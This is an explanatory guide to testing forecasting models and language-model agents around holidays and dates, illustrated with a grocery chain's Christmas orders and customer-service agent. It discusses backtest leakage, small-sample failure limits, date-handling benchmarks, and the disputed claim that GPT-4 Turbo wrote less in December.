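Forecasters call the repeated version of this test rolling-origin evaluation. *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a study of retail forecasting, describes the usual form, in which the evaluator moves the forecast date forward by a fixed step and forecasts again. For a calendar test, the evaluator should also choose some forecast dates by hand, because fixed steps may skip the day the chain places its Christmas order.

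### Keeping later data out

Later information can enter a backtest without anyone noticing. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) warns about smoothing or rescaling a whole series before splitting it into past and future. If the chain smooths its sales with a seven-day average centred on each day, the figure for 12 December already includes sales from 13 to 15 December. Using the wrong forecast distance has a similar effect. If the chain orders stock two weeks ahead, a test that gives the model sales up to the previous day includes figures the chain didn't have when it placed the order.

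Records also change after the event. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls for testers to rebuild the data as it stood on the forecast date, with the original values of any figures that were later revised. For the grocery chain, this means giving the model the weather forecast from 12 December, instead of the weather that followed, and the holiday table as it stood that day. The table shouldn't include an extra day off that the government only announced on 15 December.

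Later data can influence a test on past data through the settings people choose. In the university building test, *Machine Learning and Time-Series Foundation Models for Day-Ahead Electricity Forecasting* also scored TimesFM over 566 days from September 2022 to March 2024. It labels these scores exploratory because, although the forecasts used only earlier readings, the settings came from later validation data.

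The evaluator can check for leaks in a few minutes by replacing all data after the forecast date with random numbers and running the test again. If the forecast changes, later data is getting in. This check won't detect settings chosen with hindsight or anything a foundation model learned before the test.

That last problem is hard to avoid. The developers of a time-series foundation model may have trained it on records that include Christmas 2025, and hiding those records from its input doesn't remove what it learned from them. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) recommends testing only on dates after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. This is the safest approach, but it leaves very few holidays to test on. In early December 2026, testers of a model with a June 2026 cutoff would have one US Thanksgiving and no Christmas to use.

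In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) compared rain gauges whose records are in the training files of Chronos, a family of foundation models from Amazon, with similar gauges whose records are not. After allowing for a difference in difficulty, they estimated that exposure to the records in training could have improved the model's score by about 5% at most. They also found that rainfall from after the models' release was easier to forecast than older rainfall, by about twice the difference they wanted to measure. Comparing scores before and after a cutoff can therefore mislead, because the later period may be easier or harder.

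The 5% limit may not apply to holidays. Rain doesn't follow the calendar, but a model that had memorised an unusual Christmas could gain a lot on the days that past sales predict badly. Yang and colleagues also cite evidence of a larger effect. In an experiment from *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), adding related series from the same dates to a small model's training data changed its error by about 12% on average. A company's own sales records are probably not in any public training set, but related records may be.

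### Comparing holidays with ordinary days

The relative error change compares a model's error in the event window with its error on ordinary days:

relative error change = event error / ordinary error − 1

If the ordering model is wrong by 20 items a day in ordinary weeks and 30 at Christmas, the change in error is 30/20 − 1, or +50%. A negative value means the event was easier to forecast than ordinary weeks.

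This number should never appear alone. The table applies it to more of the results from Kreusel and colleagues. Lower errors are better.

| Method | Ordinary days | Holidays | Relative error change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the value from a week earlier | 0.97 | 2.94 | +203% |
| Average for that hour and weekday, treating holidays as Sundays | 1.09 | 1.54 | +41% |
| Chronos-2 without calendar information | 0.64 | 2.23 | +251% |
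| Chronos-2 with its best calendar inputs | 0.62 | 1.23 | +98% |

The Sunday rule has the smallest relative change, partly because it does badly on ordinary days. Chronos-2 without calendar information has the largest relative change, although its holiday error is lower than the weekly repeat's.

The table also shows why the choice of simple rule matters. The Sunday rule is as easy to compute as last week's value, and its holiday error is about a third lower than that of Chronos-2 without a calendar. A tester who compared Chronos-2 only with last week's value would miss this and conclude that the model was useful on holidays even without a calendar. It is worth trying two or three simple rules and keeping the best one for each kind of day.

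The ordinary days used for comparison should come from the same season as the event. In the university building, TimesFM's average error was 20.25 kilowatt-hours in winter and 9.89 in summer. On a measure that penalises large errors more heavily, its holiday error was 47% higher than its workday error (34.97 against 23.81). If many of the holidays fell in winter, the season could explain some of that gap. The building's record covers two winters but only one summer, and one summer is too few to tell whether the low summer error is typical.

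Measuring error as a percentage instead of in items can reverse a result. An error of 10 items when a quiet shop sells 25 is smaller in items than an error of 20 on sales of 100, but it is twice as large as a percentage (40% compared with 20%). If each unsold item costs the same, the chain should count items. Percentages are more useful for comparing shops of different sizes.

Some models also give a range that should contain the actual value 90% of the time. Testers should check how often it does during the event. Wang and colleagues found that one model's 90% ranges contained the actual traffic speed only 55% of the time when traffic was changing between free flow and congestion. A chain that set its reserve stock from a range this unreliable would run out far more often than planned.

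### Weekend traffic in San Diego

In November 2026, Bishi and colleagues published a test of this kind on traffic. They used two foundation models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5, and data from 1,248 road sensors in three datasets. The sensors in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area recorded speed, while the 716 in San Diego counted vehicles every 15 minutes.

The study examined three shifts in each dataset: from weekdays to weekends, from peak to off-peak hours, and from one group of sensors to sensors elsewhere. A forecast counted as weekend only if all 12 of its time steps fell on a Saturday or Sunday, which kept Friday evenings out of the weekend score.

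In seven of the nine cases, the models' errors stayed about the same or fell. San Diego weekends were one of the exceptions. Error there rose 29% for Chronos-2 and 8% for TimesFM compared with weekdays. The simplest rival was a historical average, which involves no foundation model at all. The table gives average errors in vehicles per 15 minutes:

| Method | Weekends | Whole test period |
|---|---|---|
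| Historical average | 21.57 | 27.93 |
| TimesFM | 23.82 | 22.20 |
| Chronos-2 | 26.14 | 21.70 |
| Graph WaveNet, trained on San Diego traffic | 16.21 | 18.50 |

The results for the whole period put the historical average well below both foundation models and don't show that it beat them at weekends. Graph WaveNet, a neural network that learns how traffic at different sensors is related, did better at weekends than over the whole period. San Diego's weekend traffic was therefore predictable, at least for a model that had learned from earlier weekends there.

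"Weekend" was too broad a category because errors differed between Saturdays and Sundays. Chronos-2's error was 67% higher on Saturdays than on weekdays but only 2% higher on Sundays. TimesFM's was 34% higher on Saturdays and 10% lower on Sundays. The gap between weekend and weekday error also grew as forecasts reached further ahead. Three hours ahead, Chronos-2's weekend error was 51% above its weekday error.

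The models' short input history may explain part of the Saturday problem. Each model received the last 512 readings, which in San Diego cover 128 hours. At 8 a.m. on a Saturday, that history starts at midnight on Monday morning, so it contains five weekdays and no earlier Saturday. On Sunday, it includes the day before, Saturday. The study reports results for shorter histories but not for any long enough to include the previous Saturday, so this explanation remains untested. It can't fully explain the problem, because in the other two datasets the models had only about 43 hours of history and their errors didn't rise at weekends. The sensors in those datasets measured speed, which may be easier to predict when roads are quiet.

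### Why statistical distance missed the problem

Teams often check for problems by measuring how much new data differs from old data. One common measure is the Wasserstein-1 distance. For two sets with the same number of readings, it is the average gap between readings of the same rank when each set is sorted from lowest to highest.

In San Diego, the distance was 55 vehicles between weekdays and weekends, 93 between the two groups of sensors and 142 between peak and off-peak hours. Only the weekend shift, the smallest of the three, made the forecasts worse, so a team that tested only the largest shifts would have missed the problem. In off-peak hours, the largest shift, both models' errors fell by about a third.

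Part of the explanation is that the models rescale every input window:

1. The model subtracts the window's average from each reading and divides by the window's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the readings vary.
2. It makes its forecast on this common scale.
3. It reverses the first step to turn the forecast back into vehicles.

Take a window with readings of 100, 200 and 300 vehicles. Adding 500 gives 600, 700 and 800, but after rescaling the two windows are identical. The forecast for the second window is therefore exactly 500 higher. If the real traffic is also 500 higher, the error doesn't change, although the distance between the two sets of readings is 500. In general, for any positive number *a* and any number *b*, such a model *f* satisfies

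*f*(*a*x + *b*) = *a* *f*(x) + *b*.

Multiplying all traffic by *a* multiplies the error in vehicles by *a* but leaves the percentage error unchanged. Bishi and colleagues checked this on the released models. Doubling a real window exactly doubled Chronos-2's forecast, and adding 1,000 changed the model's error by less than 1%, which they attributed to rounding.

The distance can also be small when the harm is large, because it doesn't depend on the order of the readings. If a city's morning and evening traffic were swapped, the distance would be zero, but a forecast based on the usual pattern would be badly wrong.

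Rescaling is only part of the explanation, because the study also calculated distances on the rescaled readings, and these didn't identify the harmful shifts either. Across all nine cases, larger distances went with slightly better forecasts, but nine cases are too few to rule out chance, so the results don't show that large shifts are safe. An evaluator still has to run the model on the date in question, at least for models that rescale their inputs.

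### Failed repairs and a simple fix

Bishi and colleagues tried several ways to fix the weekend forecasts. One was an adapter that made small adjustments to Chronos-2 for each input window. On weekday validation data, the adapter reduced its target error measure by 13%. At weekends it made that measure 8% worse, and the average error rose from 26.14 to 27.80 vehicles.

Shorter histories didn't help much either. With 48 hours of data, weekend error rose about 3% for Chronos-2 and fell about 3% for TimesFM. With 24 hours, the error rose to 29.76 for Chronos-2 and 33.15 for TimesFM.

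The team also retrained Graph WaveNet on different sets of days and found that including weekends reduced its weekend error more than adding weekday data did. Training on all the weekdays gave a weekend error of 24.67. A smaller training set that included some weekends gave 15.35, and a weekday-only set of the same size gave 29.27.

The relative error change can shrink even when forecasts get worse, as happened with one of the repairs. When the team made Graph WaveNet rescale each window as the foundation models do, the gap between its weekday and weekend errors narrowed from 43% to 26%, but its weekend error rose to 27.85. The gap narrowed because its weekday error rose proportionally more.

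The team reduced the error with a fixed rule that chose a forecasting method from the timestamp. They compared the historical average, Chronos-2 and TimesFM on validation data, separately for weekdays and weekends. Chronos-2 was the most accurate on weekdays and the historical average was the most accurate at weekends, so the rule used each method for those days. Weekend error fell to 21.57, and error over the whole period fell to 20.46, lower than either foundation model achieved alone. Graph WaveNet still had a lower error, 18.50, so the rule is most useful to a company that can't train a model on its own data.

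A rule for holidays would be harder to set up. A year has 52 weekends on which to compare methods, but a company might have data from only two or three Christmases, and the method that did best on those could have done so by chance. The rule also depends on a correct calendar. When a government turns a Saturday into a working day, a rule that checks only the day of the week will select the weekend method.

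### Reporting events and ordinary days together

A change that helps on holidays can do harm during the rest of the year. *ReasonCast* tested for this on 15,696 daily sales series from Alibaba's online marketplaces, using 15 seven-day windows: ten around holidays, three around very large sales and two in ordinary periods. The errors below are percentages of actual sales.

| Method | Holidays | Large sales | Ordinary weeks |
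|---|---|---|---|
| Small version of Chronos-2, unchanged | 31.3% | 14.6% | 7.9% |
| The same model after further training, with extra inputs | 25.6% | 13.4% | 8.9% |
| ReasonCast | 21.1% | 12.9% | 7.9% |

Further training reduced holiday error by almost six percentage points but raised ordinary error by about one. On these figures, and leaving large sales aside, total error would fall only if holiday weeks brought in more than about 14% of sales. An average over the 15 windows would hide this trade-off, because 13 of them are events and most weeks of the year are not.

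ReasonCast's language model corrects the same Chronos-2 forecast for events. Correcting the forecast every time made it worse in ordinary weeks, so the final version skips the correction when it seems unnecessary. The result is encouraging, but two ordinary weeks are weak evidence that the system will usually skip at the right time. Two weeks are too few even to show which numerical model is best, since the original Chronos had the lowest error in the January week and the newer Chronos-2 had the lowest in the March week.

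More than half of ReasonCast's average holiday improvement over the unchanged Chronos-2 came from the week beginning 12 February, just before Lunar New Year. Error that week fell from 139% to 84%. ReasonCast did worse than the unchanged model in three of the ten holiday windows, all in May, so a company that mainly cared about Mother's Day would draw the wrong conclusion from the average.

The paper also tests the effect of wrong event information. When the team reversed the language model's descriptions of each event, error rose in 13 of the 15 windows. The typical rise was under one percentage point, but in the week from 12 February it was 25 points. An evaluator can run a similar test on a holiday table by moving one holiday to the wrong date and measuring how much the error rises.

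ReasonCast's other test used M5, a public dataset of Walmart sales. It covered seven US events, from Halloween to Mother's Day, with two start dates for each. The start date sometimes changed which model did better. For Thanksgiving, the further-trained Chronos-2 was slightly better than ReasonCast in the week from 21 November (33.5% against 33.8%) but slightly worse in the week from 24 November (36.4% against 35.7%).

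All 14 M5 windows covered events. ReasonCast had a slightly lower average error than its rivals around holidays (32.6% against 33.1% for the runner-up), but without ordinary weeks nobody can calculate a relative error change or tell whether the system does harm on normal days.

### Results that leave out the holidays

Some studies report a second set of results with holidays removed. Comparing the two sets can show that a model does well on ordinary days but poorly on holidays. A reader who sees only the results without holidays could miss that weakness.

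In *On particle filters applied to electricity load forecasting* (2012), a new model had a higher error than the model already in use (1.43 against 1.23), but a lower error when bank holidays were excluded (1.17 against 1.22). A company that saw only the second comparison might have switched to the model with the larger error over the whole year.

More recent tests of French electricity forecasts show a similar pattern. In *Forecasting time series with constraints*, Doumèche, Bach and colleagues (2025) compared models' forecasts for September 2022 to February 2023. The error of one model, Viking, was 1.5 gigawatts with holidays included and 0.98 without them. France had four public holidays in that period. If the lower figure excludes those holidays and the days on either side, it omits 12 of the 181 days. The error on those 12 days would have to be roughly 4 to 5 gigawatts to produce the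 difference.

This estimate is rough, partly because the two results come from different training data. In the original comparison, Doumèche, Allioux and colleagues (2023, *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting*) removed holidays and neighbouring days from both training and testing for the second set of results. Those models therefore never had to learn holiday patterns, which may explain some of their improvement on ordinary days.

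Leaving holidays out of the test is reasonable when a company actually uses another method on those days, because the score then reflects only the work the model will do. But someone still has to test the other method on holidays, even if a person does that work by hand in a spreadsheet.

### How much five Christmases can show

If a model's true chance of failing each time is *p*, its chance of passing *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Five good Christmases in a row therefore don't rule out a 45% chance of failure at the next one, because a model with that failure rate would still pass all five about 5% of the time. The evaluator has to decide what counts as a failure before running the test, for example a forecast more than 20% below actual demand.

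The usual 95% limit is the failure rate at which such a clean record would happen only one time in twenty. For *n* passes and no failures, that rate is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Passes in a row | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |

To get the limit below 5%, the chain would need 59 independent Christmases, going back to 1967. If the model failed once in five years, the limit would rise to 66%.

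The limit doesn't mean the failure rate is probably near 45%. An engineer may have good reasons to expect a much lower rate, such as a simple model or steady sales. But those reasons come from outside the backtest, so the evaluator should record them separately.

The calculation also assumes that every Christmas has the same chance of failure, but that chance may differ when Christmas falls on a Sunday or during a pandemic. Going further back adds cases, but the older ones are less relevant because people shopped differently 15 years ago.

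Recording the size of each error gives more information than recording only a pass or fail. Suppose the relative increase in error over five Christmases was 10%, 15%, 12%, 8% and 14%. If these values follow a bell curve, the next one should fall between about 3% and 21%, with 95% confidence. That range is much more useful than knowing only that the failure rate is below 45%. However, five values can't confirm that the increases follow a bell curve, and a rare disaster, such as a Christmas with severe cold, may not resemble any of them.

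### Pooling regions and similar holidays

The chain can get more cases by dividing its records by region. Twelve regions over five years give 60 Christmases. If these were independent and the model passed all of them, its failure rate would be below 5%.

Results from different regions in the same year are not independent, because one national snowstorm or one wrong date in the holiday table can spoil the forecast for every region. A common rough correction is to divide the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of regions and *r* is the correlation between their results in the same year. *r* runs from 0, when the regions' results are unrelated, to 1, when they always pass or fail together.

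| Correlation between regions | Equivalent independent cases | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 29 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 28% |
| 1 | 5 | 45% |

Even a weak correlation between failures halves the value of the data. The chain can't calculate that correlation from a record with no failures, but it can check whether forecast errors in different regions tend to rise and fall together.

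In the San Diego study, Bishi and colleagues measured uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from their data and recalculating the results. When they drew sensors at random, the models' weekend ranking never changed, which made it look certain. But the hundreds of sensors all recorded the same few Saturdays, so they added little independent evidence about weekends. When the researchers drew whole days instead, the ranking did vary. The estimated rise in TimesFM's weekend error then ranged from −2% to +20%, so its 8% rise could be chance. Chronos-2's rise ranged from 13% to 45%, which is strong evidence of a real problem.

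Dependence doesn't always make such a large difference. When Yang and colleagues drew nearby rain gauges together instead of separately, their upper limit rose only from about 5.2% to 5.7%. The grocery chain should draw whole years, but with only five of them the estimate will still be unreliable.

Pooling regions can still reveal differences that the failure rate doesn't capture. For example, the model may fail in Scotland but not in England, perhaps because the two have different days off after New Year. Pooling also averages out local accidents, such as a burst pipe that closed one shop.

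The chain could instead pool similar holidays. England has eight bank holidays in most years, so five years give about 40 cases. If there were no failures and the cases were independent, the limit on the failure rate would be about 7%. That limit applies to a typical bank holiday, and failures could still be far more common at Christmas. In the Alibaba test, the errors of the unchanged Chronos-2 ranged from 8% around one holiday to 139% around another. Holiday windows can also overlap, so they aren't all separate cases. The ten windows in that test cover only seven occasions, and the weeks beginning on 12 and 15 February share four days.

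Pooling holidays is safer when they change behaviour in the same way, such as days when the shops close and customers stock up beforehand. The evaluator can check the grouping by leaving out one holiday at a time and seeing whether the others predict its error. The chain should report each holiday's errors alongside the pooled result, and say how many separate years they come from.

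## Testing how language models handle dates

Backtests suit models that predict numbers, but the grocery chain's customer-service agent produces text and needs different tests. The agent may have the wrong date, or have the right date but miscalculate a refund deadline from it. The date can also change its answers to questions that have nothing to do with dates. Each fault can occur without the others, so the evaluator has to test for each separately.

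### Does the model know today's date?

A language model has no clock, so unless it is given the date, it tends to answer as if the present were roughly when its training data ends. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) asked models for the current year in ten different ways. Two versions of the open model OLMo 2 gave inconsistent years before they were trained on examples of following instructions. After that training, both always answered 2023, the year their training data ended.

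Most products avoid this guess by putting the current date in the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a language model reads before the user's message. Ordinary code inserts the date, so a fixed rule can get it wrong before the model does anything. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) examines the chat templates of six open models, which are the code that arranges messages into the text a model receives. Llama 3.1's template always inserts 26 July 2024 unless the developer supplies another date. The templates for Mistral Small and Granite insert today's date only if the developer hasn't written a system prompt, so a company that adds its own instructions may remove the date without noticing. The evaluator should start by printing the full text that the model receives.

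A model can have the right date and still give a wrong answer. In January 2026, people asked Google whether 2027 was next year. AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, correctly gave the current year as 2026 but said next year was 2028. Another summary gave the current year as 2025. Landymore (2026), in *Google's AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027*, found Reddit posts showing the errors had lasted more than a week. ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also answered "no" at first, then corrected themselves, while Gemini 3 answered correctly.

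Claude's answer is the most useful to a tester. It began with "no", then correctly gave the date as 15 January 2026 and worked out that next year would be 2027. Language models write an answer piece by piece, so a model can write "no" before it has done the calculation. A customer who read the whole reply would get the right answer, but a program that used only the first word would not. Testers should therefore score the first answer and the final answer separately.

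Such errors can also occur well after the new year. On 28 May 2025, AI Overviews gave the correct day and month but said the year was 2024, according to Android Authority's *Don't Google "Is it 2025?" unless you want to laugh* (2025). The mistake appeared when users asked "Is it 2025?" The question "What year is it?" returned a plain "2025" without an AI summary, so a tester who tried only that question would have missed the fault. Google had fixed the error by 30 May.

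Supplying the date may not update everything a model has learned about time. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave models the start of a sentence, such as "In 2025 there", and checked whether the next word was more likely to be a verb in the past tense or in the present or future. The year at which the more likely tense changes from past to present or future is the current year implied by the model's grammar. A date in the system prompt made models output the intended year 94.6% of the time, but it moved the year implied by their grammar to the intended one only 1.7% of the time.

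The experiment looked only at the next word, so it doesn't show how often this causes mistakes in real conversations. But it suggests a simple test. In November 2027, the grocery chain could ask its agent about the invented allergen rule that started on 1 October and check whether the reply describes the rule as already in force.

Questions that depend on the date are better tests than asking for the date itself. If the chain accepts returns for 28 days, its test might include these:

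| Date in the system prompt | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 27 March 2027 | Is your large shop in Leeds open tomorrow? | No, it is Easter Sunday |
| 31 December 2027 | Is 2028 next year? | Yes |
| 1 January 2028 | Is 2028 next year? | No, it is this year |
| 17 January 2028 | Can I return something I bought on 20 December? | Yes, today is the last day |
| 18 January 2028 | Can I return something I bought on 20 December? | No |

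The test should also include a conversation that starts before midnight and ends after it, because some products set the date in the system prompt only once per conversation. Time zones can cause a similar fault. At 12:30 a.m. on Monday 30 August 2027, a bank holiday in England, the date in UTC is still Sunday 29 August. If the agent's server uses UTC, the agent may give a customer Sunday's opening hours instead of Monday's.

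### Calculating with dates

*When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) introduced CivilTime-Bench, a set of questions about clock changes, time zones, working days and week numbers. Some questions have no valid answer. For example, 1:30 a.m. on 28 March 2027 will not exist in Britain, because the clocks skip that hour. If the instructions require it, the model has to reply "ABSTAIN" instead of inventing a time. Other questions have two valid answers, because a time such as 1:30 a.m. on 31 October 2027 happens twice in Britain. Depending on the instructions, the model may have to give both answers, or only the first or second.

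The benchmark scores answers by exact match, after a program corrects small differences in format, such as missing seconds. An answer that is one minute out scores zero. This is strict but reasonable for a booking system, where a delivery time is either right or wrong.

The table shows the percentage of exact matches on 500 realistic questions. GPT-5 Pro wrote the questions, and three people checked them.

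| Model | Question only | With rules and answer format | With eight worked examples as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 73.2 | 73.0 | 67.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 57.8 | 63.0 | 63.6 |
| Phi-4 | 28.0 | 45.0 | 46.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 17.0 | 20.8 | 35.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12.0 | 30.2 | 41.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.2 | 13.2 | 51.8 |

The benchmark also included a version of Llama 3.1 that had not been trained to follow instructions. Without further guidance, it mostly repeated the question, so its score of zero does not measure its ability to calculate.

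GPT-5-nano's lower score with eight examples is probably misleading, because 88 of the model's 500 answers were missing and the benchmark counted them as wrong. The model got about 339 of the other 412 right, or 82%. Testers should report missing answers separately, because they may come from a connection problem or a usage limit rather than a mistake about dates.

These scores can't be used to judge the best models of late 2026. The test covered only small or light versions of models and limited each answer to 128 tokens (roughly 100 words), which left little room for step-by-step reasoning. The models also had no tools for running code. A company that uses a stronger model should run the questions on that model, with the tools and answer length that its customers will get.

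On a larger set of 10,000 computer-generated questions, giving Phi-4 the rules and the required format raised the share of its answers in a valid format from 74.6% to 97.8%. But its share of correct answers fell from 40.8% to 35.8%.

Training on similar questions also gave a false impression of progress. After further training, four models scored between 74.6% and 86.6% on new questions from the program that generated their training questions. On the realistic questions, the three with valid results scored only 36.6% to 45.2%. The grocery chain should therefore write some of its test questions in the words customers use, such as "a week on Friday".

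The reference answers need checking too. The larger set has 1,134 questions about ambiguous times, but 964 of the reference answers give the same time twice when they should give two different times. If the time in the question does occur twice, a model that correctly gives both times will be marked wrong.

Testers should also count unnecessary abstentions. If 20 of 500 questions have no valid answer, a model that abstains on all 500 gets those 20 right but is useless. Testers should therefore report two separate figures, the share of impossible times the model catches and the share of ordinary questions it refuses to answer.

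### Other calendars and models that run code

Customers may also ask about dates in other calendars, such as when Ramadan starts. *SPAN* (Miao, Fu and Wei, 2025) tests language models on converting dates between the ordinary calendar and five others: Chinese lunar, Hebrew, Islamic, Persian and Shaka (an Indian calendar). A typical question gives today's date in one calendar and asks for the date ten days later in another. It has 1,780 questions for each of 21 dates between 1960 and 2060, or 37,380 in total.

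Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 34.5%. They did worse on future dates than on past ones, which is a serious weakness when they are used for planning. They also had more trouble converting dates into the ordinary calendar than out of it. All six models are now old, so their pattern of errors is more useful than their scores for designing a test.

The average includes yes-or-no questions, on which the models scored about 19 percentage points higher than on questions that required a date. The right answer to all of these yes-or-no questions was "yes", so a model that always agreed would get full marks on them. Anyone who reuses the test should change half of these questions so that the right answer is "no".

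Running code helped far more than extra reasoning. When Miao and colleagues let GPT-4o write short programs that called a calendar-conversion tool, its accuracy rose to 95.31%. OpenAI's o1, a model designed to reason at length, scored 59.29% without tools, and GPT-4o with web search scored 43.69%.

The same conversion tool produced the reference answers, so the 95% shows that GPT-4o could use the tool, but an error in the tool would have gone unnoticed. This matters for holidays such as Eid, where the tool's date may differ from the one set by religious authorities. The evaluator therefore needs to compare the tool's answers with official announcements.

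When an agent runs code to work out dates, the tester has to find out whether a wrong answer came from the trained model or from the fixed rules in the tool. The model may not call the tool at all, or may pass it the wrong date. A British customer who writes "3/4/2027" means 3 April, for example, but the model may read it as 4 March. The tool can also give a wrong answer when the model uses it correctly, for example because its time zone database is out of date. The tester can easily tell these faults apart by recording the dates that go into the tool and the dates that come out.

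### When the date changes unrelated answers

Changing the date often changes a language model's answer to a maths problem, though it shouldn't. Zahran and colleagues measured this effect on six open models with between 3 and 24 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They gave each model 96 questions from each of four standard tests, which covered general knowledge, maths, programming and following instructions. They set the models to always choose the most likely next token, so repeating a run with the same date and settings gave identical answers, and any difference between two dates came from the date.

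Between two ordinary dates from 2024 to 2026, a median of 6.6% of questions switched between right and wrong. This share is the churn. If *a* questions go from right to wrong, *b* go from wrong to right and the test has *n* questions, then

churn = (*a* + *b*) / *n*

change in score = (*b* − *a*) / *n*.

On a test of 500 questions, 6.6% churn means the date alone flips about 33 answers. If 17 answers get worse and 16 get better, the score moves by only 0.2 percentage points, and someone who looks only at the score will think almost nothing happened.

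In one example of a flip, Llama 3.2 was asked which values of *x* make *x*² + 1 equal zero in a number system where 1 + 1 = 0. It gave the right answer, *x* = 1, when the date in its system prompt was 12 February 2025. With the date changed to 10 February 2025, it wrote that 1 + 1 is 2 and concluded that there was no solution.

The next table shows each model's average churn over the four tests. The last column comes from changing the batch size, the number of questions a computer processes together, while keeping the date fixed.

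| Model | Two ordinary dates | Two consecutive days | Different batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.0% | 4.2% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.3% | 3.6% | 4.7% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 15.9% | 16.0% | 16.4% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 5.9% | 6.1% | 4.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 9.5% | 8.9% | 8.6% |

For four of the six models, moving the date by one day changed the output about as much as moving it by months or years. The date seems to act mostly as a small random disturbance, like a change in batch size. The Llama models are an exception. Their output depends more on the month, so moving the date within a month usually changes it less.

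Scores changed by a median of 2.3 points, much less than the share of answers that flipped. Random flips could account for a change of about that size. On 96 questions, 6.6% churn is about six flips, and if each were equally likely to help or hurt, the score would move by about 2.1 points on average. A 500-question test would reduce that to about 0.9 points, but the same share of answers would still flip.

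Zahran and colleagues also tested how often models refused harmless requests that sounded dangerous, and found no statistically significant change in the refusal rate between ordinary dates.

### No date or season is consistently better

Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Dating the Model*, tested nine models with each date of 2024 in turn in the system prompt. For each model and task, they measured the gap between the best and worst dates of the year in percentage points.

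| Task | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 2.5 | 6.1 |
| Maths problems | 7.8 | 14.4 |
| Programming | 4.8 | 7.3 |

Translations also varied with the date. The gaps were larger for maths than for multiple choice, probably because a long answer gives an early change more chances to affect what follows. Asking one model to reason step by step before choosing an answer made its scores vary more, and giving models worked examples hardly helped.

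These gaps are much larger than the 2.3 points in the other study, but they are between the best and worst of 366 dates, which differ far more than two typical dates do. If the scores follow a bell curve, the gap between the extremes is about five times the average gap between two random dates. The average maths gap of 7.8 points would then correspond to about 1.5 points between two typical dates.

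Even so, a typical difference can change a ranking. With 26 June 2024 in the system prompt, Qwen3-Next came first on a general-knowledge test and the larger GPT-OSS model came second. With 27 June, they swapped places, and Llama 3.1 70B rose from fifth to third.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then checked whether accuracy on the multiple-choice tests depended on the time of year, and found no date or season that was consistently better. The median correlation between date and accuracy was 0.02, where zero means no trend. On a given date, two models were both above or both below their own yearly averages 51% of the time, almost exactly what chance would produce. The result was the same when they compared one model's accuracy on two different tests.

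A few models may still have had a real trend over the year, since the correlations for individual models and tests ranged from −0.40 to 0.53. But these trends had no common direction, so a company can't assume that its model will do worse in winter or better in spring.

The effect also appears in a closed model. From 3 to 9 December 2025, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, for which OpenAI's servers supply the date. Scores on a set of difficult science questions varied by up to 4 points over the week. The team ran every test twice each day and got the same score both times, so random variation is an unlikely explanation. A change to OpenAI's system during the week is harder to rule out.

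### Did GPT-4 Turbo write less in December?

In late 2023, users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy. Some suggested that it had learned from its training data that people slow down in December. The developer Rob Lynch tested this idea on GPT-4 Turbo with a single programming task and two system prompts, one giving the month as May and the other as December. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his website, Lynch reported 477 answers for each month, with an average length of 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December, a difference of about 5%. A t-test gave a probability below one in four million that a difference this large would arise by chance.

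Others failed to reproduce the result. According to Ximalaya Technology Team's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?*, one user collected 80 answers for each month and found no statistically significant difference. Science Times (2023) reported that the AI researcher Ian Arawjo also found no effect with a sample of 240. Arawjo argued that Lynch should not have used a t-test, because the answer lengths didn't follow a bell curve.

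That objection is fairly weak, since a t-test usually copes with uneven data when each group has hundreds of values. The smaller replication is weak evidence too. Lynch's figures imply that individual answers varied by about 630 characters around the average. With that much variation, a test with 80 answers per month would miss a real difference of 212 characters more than 40% of the time. Arawjo's failed replication is stronger evidence. If it used 240 answers per month, it would have detected a difference of that size about 95% of the time.

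The bigger problem is that Lynch used only one system prompt for each month. The 477 answers show that the two prompts probably produced answers of different lengths, but not that December caused the difference. Two prompts with different dates in May might have differed just as much. Collecting more answers to the same two prompts would not show whether December was the cause.

Zahran and colleagues later found that the length of an individual answer changed by an average of 5% to 27% between two ordinary dates, depending on the model. Their models always chose the most likely token, whereas Lynch averaged hundreds of varied answers, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But they do show that a 5% difference on one task could plausibly come from an ordinary change of date, without any seasonal effect.

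The December claim is therefore unproven, as Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* also concluded at the time. The 2026 search for seasonal patterns didn't disprove it, because that search measured accuracy instead of length and didn't include GPT-4 Turbo. The users' complaints are weak evidence for the claim, because OpenAI may have changed the model that autumn. Even if the model did write shorter code in December, that code wasn't necessarily worse.

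### A sound December test

A better test would need no more answers than Lynch collected. The tester could spread 480 answers per month over 12 dates and 40 tasks:

1. Choose 12 dates in May and 12 in December, with four from each of three years and a similar mix of weekdays.
2. Choose 40 tasks that have nothing to do with the date, and use the same 40 for every date.
3. Run all the tasks on one version of the model, in random order and within a few hours, changing only the system-prompt date.
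4. Calculate the average length of the 40 answers for each date, which gives 24 averages.
5. Compare the gap between May and December with the variation between dates inside each month.

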